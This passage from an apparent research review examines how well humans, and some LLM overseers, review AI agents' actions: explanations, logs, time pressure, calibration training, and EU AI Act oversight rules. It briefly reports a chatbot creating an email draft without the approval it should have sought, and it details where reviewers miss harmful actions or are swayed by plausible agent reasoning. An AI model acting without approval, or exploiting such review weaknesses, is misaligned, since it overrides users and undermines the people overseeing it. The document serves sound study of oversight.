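Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. Overall accuracy is a weak test, because a moderator who removed every post would have been right 90% of the time. The posts with deliberately wrong explanations are a better test. In each set of 800 posts, 80 were harmless but came with an explanation of how they supposedly broke the policy, and another 80 broke the policy in a different way from the one given. Accuracy didn't change significantly on either group, so the moderators seem to have judged the posts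 for themselves. The experiment didn't measure their confidence.

The highlights were easy to check because they pointed to words the moderators had to read anyway. The generic text told experienced moderators little they didn't already know, and 80% said they looked at it only when in doubt. For an agent's command, an equivalent highlight might mark `-delete` and the folder it applies to. This could save a reviewer some time, but the reviewer couldn't see from the command that measurements would be lost, whereas a moderator can see an insult in a post.

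### Explanations that people can't check

Moderators can read a post and decide for themselves. Many users of agents don't have the knowledge to do the same with a shell script. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created a comparable situation with science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and 25 people used each display. Accepting a wrong answer counts as a miss, and d′ and the threshold again come from the published rates:

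| Display | Right answers accepted | Misses | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the two-sided arguments and the full reasoning improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) by about the same amount. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved it. The full reasoning also made people readier to accept answers, so they missed as many wrong ones as people who saw no explanation. The two-sided arguments didn't change people's threshold for accepting answers, which makes them better for a reviewer whose job is to stop harm. But with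 about 100 wrong answers per display, a 7-point drop in misses could easily be due to chance.

People also seem to have used their impression of an explanation as a guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who missed flawed steps in a model's reasoning trusted it more than people who noticed them. This doesn't show that trust made people miss the flaws, because noticing a flaw would lower most people's trust.

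An AI's reasoning can persuade people even when they know something important that the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had crucial information and knew that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. A developer who knows that a colleague needs the ".tmp" files is in a similar position when the agent gives a plausible reason for deleting them.

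### The displays people prefer

Choosing a display by asking reviewers which one they like would be risky. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in a model's worked solutions, presented in six formats. The most popular format, which began with a plan and then carried it out, was the favourite of 26% of participants, compared with 22% for plain step-by-step text. But participants located 95.5% of the planted errors in the plain text and only 57.1% in the format that began with a plan.

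They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions in the planned format, compared with 7.7% in the plain one, although that gap is probably only about three judgements. The formats came from different instructions to the model, so they also differed in wording and length. The result suggests that a clear plan can make it harder to find the step that went wrong, although users of Claude Code reject many of the plans they see.

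A clear layout may also make people more confident. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning with two visual versions of it. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 with the two visual versions. Several said the clearer organisation made them more confident. But the questions were so easy that the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement in accuracy.

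### Longer records and AI overseers

Some organisations have one language model review another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how reviewing models respond to longer records. Their study is a useful comparison with research on human reviewers, but it is not evidence about people.

Five models made 4,551 judgements of restaurant recommendations across 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of the user's criteria or broke one of them. Whenever the restaurant broke one, the evidence included a review that showed the error. The researchers varied only how much checking the assistant claimed in its record and whether each review named the restaurant it described.

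The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors however long the record was, so longer records could hardly improve detection. But when the reviews had no restaurant names, false rejections rose from 39% with no record to 60% with a detailed one. In the experiment with four displays, people also rejected more harmless actions when they had a log, but they caught many more harmful ones.

Naming the restaurants reduced false rejections in every model. Without the names, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct recommendations were that they couldn't match a review to a restaurant, a reason that no longer appeared once the names were included. Longer records still led to more false rejections in three of the five models.

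One model, Qwen3-Next, was almost equally confident when right and wrong. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. The averages were 75.6 and 91.3 for Gemma 3, and 66.1 and 79.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. A team could therefore have a person review the less confident rejections by Gemma or Opus, but this would not work with Qwen.

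### Do explanations inform or reassure?

If explanations give reviewers useful information, reviewers should get better at telling acceptable actions from unacceptable ones (a higher d′), and their confidence should rise mainly for correct decisions. If explanations only reassure reviewers, they should approve more actions of both kinds and feel more confident even when they are wrong.

There is evidence that explanations and action records can help reviewers catch errors, and that they can make reviewers surer about the errors they miss. In the experiment with four displays, more facts led to a higher d′ and fewer misses. In the third Microsoft study, people caught no more errors but felt surer about the ones they missed. The full reasoning in Palod and colleagues' study seems to have had both effects.

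The difference may depend on whether reviewers can check an explanation against something other than the agent's own account. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research that found explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people check only if it takes little effort.

If an agent ticks every requirement on a checklist even for most of its wrong answers, a full set of ticks should barely raise a reviewer's confidence. The ticks should raise it a lot if they come from an independent test that few wrong answers pass. The two checklists could look identical on the screen, so reviewers need to know where the ticks come from.

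The displays differ in what a reviewer can check and what stays hidden:

| Display | What the reviewer can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List of changes awaiting approval | The changed files | Effects outside the filesystem |
| Consequence statement with links | The recorded events behind it | Anything the monitor failed to record |
| Labelled highlights | The highlighted text | Effects that the text doesn't mention |
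| Requirements and assumptions with links | The evidence for each item | Requirements that nobody listed |
| Summary without links | Nothing beyond the summary | Mistakes within the steps |

Links to evidence help only if reviewers open them. All three displays in the second Microsoft study linked to screenshots, but some participants didn't open every screenshot for a claim. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore proposes a follow-up in which some consequence statements are deliberately wrong or incomplete. If the researchers also recorded participants' confidence, they could see whether it fell when the linked events didn't support the statement.

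Checking that a record is complete is much harder than checking individual facts in it. A participant in the third Microsoft study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Records can also leave out whether an action was approved. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot had created an email draft without asking, and the sign that it had skipped approval was in the browser's developer console, where few users would look.

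Software practitioners also want information that these displays mostly lack. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, they care whether an action matches what they asked for, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The log and the consequence display help with the first by quoting the user's instruction. No display in these experiments stated whether the action was reversible, which a reviewer needs to know to decide how sure to be before approving.

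## What time pressure does to decisions and confidence

Displays with more information take longer to read, so a reviewer in a hurry may decide before reaching the line that matters.

### A model of when to stop

Psychologists often describe choices between two options with the drift diffusion model. In this model, as *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains, evidence starts between two boundaries and accumulates until it reaches one of them, which settles the choice. For a reviewer, one boundary would mean "approve" and the other "reject". The evidence moves towards the right answer on average, but it is noisy and sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first.

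If both boundaries are equally far from the start, the model gives

Share of right decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

Average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

Here v is the drift rate, which is how fast evidence for the right answer builds up, and a is the distance to either boundary. The noise has a variance of 1 per second, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With some invented values, the results are:

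| Action | v | a | Right decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no hurry | 0.2 | 5 | 88% | 19 s |
| Hard, no hurry | 0.1 | 5 | 73% | 23 s |
| Easy, in a hurry | 0.2 | 2.5 | 73% | 6 s |
| Hard, in a hurry | 0.1 | 2.5 | 62% | 6 s |

People in a hurry decide on less evidence, which corresponds to a smaller boundary, *a*. In an experiment in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the fitted boundary was 1.63 when people were told to be accurate and 1.29 when they were told to be fast. In the simple model, a drop of that size would reduce accuracy from 90% to 85% and shorten the average decision by about 30%.

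*Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* found lower accuracy under greater time pressure, even among decisions that took about equally long. A lower boundary can explain this, because accuracy in the simple model depends on how far away the boundary is, not on when the evidence reaches it. Logged response times therefore might not distinguish a hurried reviewer from a careful one.

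### Why confidence may not fall with accuracy

How sure a hurried reviewer feels depends on how they turn evidence into confidence. Suppose half the actions are easy and half are hard. Without time pressure, the reviewer in the table is right 81% of the time and has learned to say "81% sure". In a hurry, they are right only 68% of the time. If they realise that they are deciding on less evidence, they can lower their confidence to 68% and stay calibrated. But if they say "81%" whenever they feel they have seen enough to decide, they will be overconfident by 13 percentage points.

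*How Sure is the Driver?*, a study of drivers turning left across traffic, compares models in which confidence depends only on the evidence at the moment of decision with models in which evidence keeps accumulating afterwards. In the second kind, later evidence tends to count against a wrong decision, so confidence becomes better at separating right decisions from wrong ones. This may not help a reviewer of agents much, because the command may already have run before the reviewer starts to doubt the decision. It also complicates experiments in which people decide in a hurry but can take their time over the confidence rating, because the rating may reflect evidence they didn't have when they decided.

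Time pressure sometimes lowers confidence about as much as accuracy. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved abstract reasoning puzzles with no time limit, in 20 minutes or in 10. Compared with no limit, the 10-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69. Even the 20-minute limit, which was comfortable for most people, lowered accuracy by 0.35 and confidence by 0.39. These differences are relative to the spread between people, so confidence and accuracy may not have fallen by the same number of percentage points.

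### Following an AI against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how a timer affects people who are given an AI's advice. Participants used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1 point, and one that treated fewer symptoms scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and a second-best one and a wrong one 20% of the time each.

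In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. One timer showed the time left overall, and the other was set to 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned red when the time was up, but people could still answer. "Bad advice followed" in the table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

| Condition | Timers | Average score | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
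|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| AI's advice shown first | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| AI's advice shown first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| Own answer first, then advice | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

When the AI's advice was shown first, the timers nearly halved the time per puzzle and hardly changed the average score, but people followed bad advice much more often. The average score doesn't reveal this because people who rely more on the AI also follow more of its good advice, and copying every recommendation would have scored about 0.70.

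Answering before seeing the advice limited the damage but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under time pressure. It seemed to help some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of participants who followed the most bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. Similarly, reviewers of AI agents' actions could decide before they see a risk classifier's verdict.

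An earlier experiment with 159 people gave weaker results. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they saw the advice first, they followed 51% of the bad advice without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But after working under time pressure, people kept up much of their speed once the timers disappeared. Reviewers who learn to click quickly during a busy week might likewise keep doing so in a quiet one.

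Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. Perhaps people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer came first, although the small rise from 36% to 44% in the table doesn't quite fit this explanation. Swaroop and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their experiments can't show whether people knew they were accepting more bad advice.

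### Pathologists with ten seconds

One experiment with medical experts did record confidence, and three papers describe it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) covers confidence under time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) covers wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis.

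The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model that was accurate on about half of the images. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

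| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average confidence, with AI (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.63 |

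In the fourth row, an estimate counts as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common DNA test. The countdown made pathologists lean more on the AI, but wrong advice did not overturn more of their correct estimates. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made those mistakes more severe, but the rise from 19.4 to 27.8 points is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

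Confidence hardly changed under time pressure, but this is weak evidence of overconfidence because the average error with AI hardly changed either. The round in which pathologists worked alone would be a better test because the countdown affected their accuracy more clearly, but the published comparison of confidence covers only the round with AI.

Pathologists in the experiment were more confident than usual in mistakes that the AI shared. When a pathologist's first estimate was wrong and the AI's was close to it and wrong in the same direction, confidence in the final estimate averaged 3.87, compared with 3.64 overall. When the first estimate was wrong but the AI's was more than 15 points away from it, confidence averaged 3.24. Some of the difference may come from the images, since a person and an AI are more likely to give similar estimates when an image is easy to read.

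These results may not carry over to ordinary work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. The same is probably true of people who review agent actions.

### Does taking longer help?

Even if hurrying lowers accuracy, slow decisions aren't necessarily more accurate than fast ones. The 117 internal medicine residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 seconds over wrong ones. The comparison is within each resident, so it doesn't just reflect faster residents being better doctors.

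The experiment randomised which other cases residents assessed before they diagnosed eight written cases. Each earlier case came with a suggested diagnosis, and the researchers hoped that having it fresh in mind would lead some residents to give it again where it was wrong. This didn't work reliably. Residents took as long as they liked, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if someone had made them slow down.

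The model above predicts the same pattern, as *Evidence or Confidence* explains. When people use the same boundary throughout, longer decisions tend to be less accurate, even though raising the boundary would improve accuracy. In the table of invented values, hard actions take 23 seconds and easy ones take 19, and people are right less often on the hard ones. The residents' paper gives the residents' poor judgement of their own performance as a reason to doubt that difficulty explains the whole difference. But weak evidence can slow people down whether or not they realise they are likely to be wrong.

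The residents also showed some confidence discrimination. Within each resident, confidence was about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, although residents gave the ratings after finishing all the cases, when they had had more time to think. The weak link between residents' average confidence and average accuracy (R² = 0.03) understates how informative their confidence was. With only eight cases each, luck alone would move a resident's score by about 17 percentage points, which would hide much of any real relationship.

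This didn't mean that residents knew when to look further. They wanted to consult another source for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra time would probably help little if people spent it on cases they had already got right.

#### Time people choose to spend

A reviewer who takes longer over an action may already suspect a fault. This may partly explain why the programmers who caught hidden defects took longer than those who missed them. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting an AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They may have become more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad, or they may have slowed down because they already disagreed with the advice.

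Fast decisions can also be accurate. In an experiment in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, people judged the direction of moving dots, and their more confident choices were both faster and more accurate.

A forced delay helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. In the model, if the drift rate is zero, the reviewer is right half the time however long they wait. Looking at `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` for another 30 seconds won't reveal which files it would delete, but listing the files in that time might. The residents' paper reports that, in trials it cites, checklists and training meant to make doctors think more slowly or analytically did not improve diagnostic accuracy.

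### Seconds per post

Content moderators work under time pressure that few experiments reproduce. Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) reports a pace of 600 to 800 items a day, which is 36 to 48 seconds per item over an eight-hour shift without breaks. At the faster pace, spending five minutes on a difficult post uses up the time for about eight average ones.

Newer figures are scarce. Tonneau and colleagues simulated how many moderators Twitter would need, assuming that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour (36 seconds per tweet) and that three moderators check every tweet. They describe this set-up as probably more thorough than actual practice. The experiment with Snapchat's moderators measured actual review times. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which implies that they normally took about 18 seconds.

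Many posts are obvious within a second or two, so averages like these don't show that moderators decide too fast. But a similar quota would leave little time for reviewing agents' actions. At 36 seconds per action, a reviewer would have less time than the median decision with the full log, which took 39 seconds in the experiment with four displays. A developer using their own agent has no quota, but still has a reason to hurry because the agent stops work until they answer.

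## Whether feedback and training improve calibration

A developer who answers forty approval prompts a day gets plenty of practice but little feedback. That feedback is late and partial, and nearly all of it concerns approvals that went wrong. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, point out that clinicians similarly rarely hear about their wrong diagnoses and often take silence to mean they were right.

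The feedback that reviewers do get can make their calibration worse. The reviewer in the earlier example was underconfident about approvals and far too sure of rejections. Learning that a few approvals turned out badly will probably make this reviewer even less sure of approvals, and nothing will correct the overconfidence about rejections.

An organisation can try to make reviewers better at detecting harm, help them match their confidence to their accuracy, or correct their stated confidence afterwards with a formula. Any of these can reduce calibration error, so a lower error doesn't show which one caused it.

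### Learning to diagnose, or learning to doubt

Staal and colleagues randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options and rating their confidence from 0 to 10. After each X-ray, one group learned only whether they were right, another saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation, and the third got no feedback. Everyone then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

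| Result on the new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 5.74 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| R², easy cases | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| R², difficult cases | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If we read the ratings as percentages, interns without feedback were overconfident by 8 points, and the two groups that received feedback were underconfident by 1 and 4 points. Feedback raised interns' confidence by 6 points, but it raised their accuracy by 16 to 19 points, which eliminated the overconfidence. They clearly got better at reading X-rays, but as Staal and colleagues acknowledge, it is much less clear that they got better at judging their own accuracy.

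The R² values show how closely interns' average confidence went with their average accuracy, not whether the two matched. A group in which everyone was exactly 30 points overconfident would have an R² of 1. The rise from 0.06 to 0.22 on easy cases could also be luck, since groups of this size would differ that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The figures for difficult cases come from only two X-rays, so they are weak evidence that feedback doesn't help there. Across all three groups, interns were overconfident by about 14 points on those two X-rays.

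Feedback requires reference answers, which are scarce in agent review, but people can be asked to argue against their own decisions without them. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested this on 61 final-year medical students in Brazil, who had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 photographs of skin lesions. After each one, 33 students spent three and a half minutes listing evidence for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other 28 searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. All the students then gave a final diagnosis.

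The students who reflected were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the others. About half of that gap existed before the reflection, perhaps because the researchers assigned whole teaching groups instead of randomising individuals. Reflection didn't make students less confident. Their confidence averaged 64%, against 59% in the other group. They were overconfident by 15 points and the other group by 20, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six lesions that students found hardest, both groups were overconfident by about 36 points.

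### Calibrating people before they see AI advice

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared three methods of improving calibration with 241 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to explain why a prediction might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another bet coins on each prediction. The third made 20 practice predictions, saw the right answer and a label such as "over-confident" after each, and looked at their own calibration curve at the end. A control group had no help.

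People who argued against themselves and people who got feedback had lower calibration error than the control group, but people who bet did not have measurably lower error. Accuracy was higher with all three methods, but none reliably reduced the share of predictions that were confident and wrong. Arguing against oneself was also the most tiring method, so it is a poor fit for a reviewer with forty prompts a day. People also couldn't tell whether they needed help. The control group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the argument and feedback groups rated theirs.

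Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method on 117 people who would receive advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who had received feedback rejected less of the AI's correct advice than the control group did, and they were more accurate both before and after seeing the advice. But they followed its wrong advice about as often. They were also more inclined to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but it led to more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

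The feedback group had also seen 20 extra examples with answers, so the benefit may come partly from practice at predicting incomes. A fairer control group would have seen the same answers without the calibration labels. No one seems to have directly replicated the study. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, estimated from an experiment with 121 people that setting self-confidence at the right level could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. That figure is an upper limit on what such methods could achieve, not a measured effect of training.

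### Changing how sure people feel

How sure people feel can change while their ability stays the same. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. They judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged new images on their own. The AI was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

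Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability term of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. When they said "90%", they were right roughly two times in three before seeing the AI and roughly three times in four afterwards. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups. Nobody seemed to learn which cells were hard to judge, and people had simply become less extreme in their confidence. Li and colleagues also found that people's confidence moves towards an AI's, but in their experiment this mostly made overconfident people's calibration worse.

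A classifier that understates its certainty could therefore help train people who review agents' actions, but it would be a bad idea in the live queue, where reviewers need to know how much to trust it.

Other experiments suggest that the general level of confidence is easier to change than confidence discrimination. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* describes two experiments with 518 people, about half of whom got feedback after every judgement. Feedback improved calibration, but even after seven days of training it had not improved people's ability to do the task or to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Feedback doesn't always improve calibration, though. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave one group a score after every answer and told them after each block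 how over- or underconfident they had been, but the group's calibration did not improve.

Studies that compare people only before and after training can be misleading, because confidence also changes without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, average underconfidence fell from 14.5 points to 6.3 over the experiment, and it fell significantly even in the group that received no feedback.

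### Correcting confidence with a formula

A team can also leave the reviewer's habits alone and translate their statements. The reviewer in the earlier example was right in 78% of decisions marked "90%" and 66% of those marked "60%". The log-odds formula from the experiment with rare cancer cells can correct both figures. It multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by α and adds β to get the log-odds of the corrected one, so the two known points give two equations:

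1.266 = α × 2.197 + β

0.663 = α × 0.405 + β

Subtracting one from the other gives α = 0.336, and then β = 0.527. The formula also covers confidence levels the reviewer hasn't used yet. A "99%" becomes 89%, and a "75%" becomes 71%. With more than two confidence levels, an analyst would choose the α and β that fit best. *Can a Calibration Metric Be Both Testable and Actionable?* (Rossellini et al., 2025) lists isotonic regression and Platt scaling, a close relative of this method, among the popular corrections.

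On these 200 decisions, the correction reduces calibration error from 0.105 to zero, but only because two constants can always fit two points. The reviewer's next few hundred decisions will show whether it works. The 66% comes from only 50 decisions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 79%. The method can work well with more data. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a version of the formula cut the reliability term of the AI's own probabilities from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing the AI's accuracy.

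The correction can't improve confidence discrimination. Because α is positive, a higher stated confidence always becomes a higher corrected one, so every pair of a right and a wrong decision keeps its order and the area under the ROC curve stays at 0.56. The same is true of any formula that keeps the ratings in order. Isotonic regression can shift the area a little by merging neighbouring levels, but it can't separate two decisions that had the same rating.

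A team needs new information to improve discrimination. One source is a second rating, since *Think twice* found that the average of two confidence ratings was more informative than the first alone. Another is the decision itself, which takes less effort to collect. If the team corrects this reviewer's approvals and rejections separately, the four combinations of decision and confidence rating become 95% and 93% for approvals, and 25% and 21% for rejections, and the area under the ROC curve rises from 0.56 to 0.89.

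The formula scores this well only because it treats the reviewer's rejections as probably wrong, which they usually are. Among the approvals alone, the area is 0.52, so the team still has almost no way of telling the 8 misses from the 138 correct approvals.

A correction also goes out of date. If feedback teaches the reviewer to say "78%" instead of "90%", the old formula will turn that into 72%, which is too low. A change in the base rate of harm would also make the formula inaccurate. And because the correction doesn't change how sure the reviewer feels at the prompt, it gives them no reason to open the files before clicking.

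### Whether gains last and carry over

Most of these experiments tested people within about an hour of training them. The interns' new X-rays also showed the same five diagnoses as the ones they had practised on, so the trial doesn't show whether their calibration would carry over to an unfamiliar disease.

An older experiment suggests that calibration training transfers only partly to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This rapid improvement suggests that people mainly changed how they used the probability scale. If so, an organisation may get nearly as much benefit from one good session as from eleven.

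In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter over eight sessions. Some earned points for accurate confidence and others for performance on the task. The first group improved on both calibration and meta-d′/d′, and their better calibration carried over to a memory test.

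Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that training had caused the improvement in meta-d′/d′. It had appeared suddenly at the start of training, when the earlier researchers introduced rewards and changed what the ratings meant. The lowest rating had meant roughly "I'm guessing", but under the new points system it meant "I'm certainly wrong". When Rouy and colleagues kept the rewards and the scale constant, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect on meta-d′/d′. They had only 18 participants, so the question is still open. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a meta-analysis of 46 articles by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, found an average improvement of 0.62 standard deviations in that ratio, but it combines very different kinds of training.

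There is a little evidence about longer periods. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence. But football forecasters learn the result of every game, which may keep them calibrated in a way that approving an agent's commands does not.

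If training mostly changes people's general level of confidence, it could make their calibration worse on some actions. Suppose a reviewer practises on difficult shell scripts and learns to lower their confidence by 20 points. On simple file edits, where they were already well calibrated, they would become underconfident by 20 points and might waste time rechecking edits they had judged correctly. To learn which actions call for lower confidence, the reviewer would need feedback on both kinds, with the results shown separately.

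## Whether measures of oversight should score calibration

An organisation can't correct reviewers' overconfidence if it hasn't measured it. The usual records of human review show that a person was present, what they clicked and how long the decision took, but not how confident they were.

### What organisations record now

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a reviewer | Someone had the chance to stop the action | Whether they would have recognised harm |
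| Approval rate | How often flagged actions go ahead | How many approvals were misses |
| Override rate | How often people go against an alert or an AI's output | How often they were right to |
| Review time | How long the prompt was open | Whether anyone was reading it |

The presence of a human reviewer is the weakest of these measures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to a decision process doesn't in itself improve outcomes. The override rate needs careful interpretation because "override" usually means rejecting a system's output in writing about AI oversight, but not in clinical software.

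Regulators have treated agreement with the AI as a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The law might then treat their decisions as fully automated. Monitoring needs to check for genuine assessment as well as agreement, because agreement also rises when the AI improves. For example, a reviewer might reject 60% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. If a better agent reduces the share of harmful actions from 10% to 1%, the reviewer's approval rate rises from 89.5% to 94.5%, even though they judge actions the same way as before.

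Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at combinations of records. Attention may be slipping if review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, if reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are more informative than a single rate, but experience can also produce some of them, since people get faster at a task they have learned.

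Detailed activity logs don't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, typing speed, deletions, cursor movement, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the hidden defects that programmers fixed from those they missed. Programmers did spend more of their time without typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%), perhaps because they were reading. Monitoring software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could therefore flag the wrong people.

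### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight. Its Article 14, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside that category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

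- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch or how well their confidence should match their accuracy. Its closest requirement is the duty concerning automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe as a duty on providers to enable awareness. But a reviewer can know that people in general trust AI too much without knowing which of their own approvals were mistakes.

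For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second person adds little protection if the same photographs mislead both, and the rule sets no minimum accuracy for either of them.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

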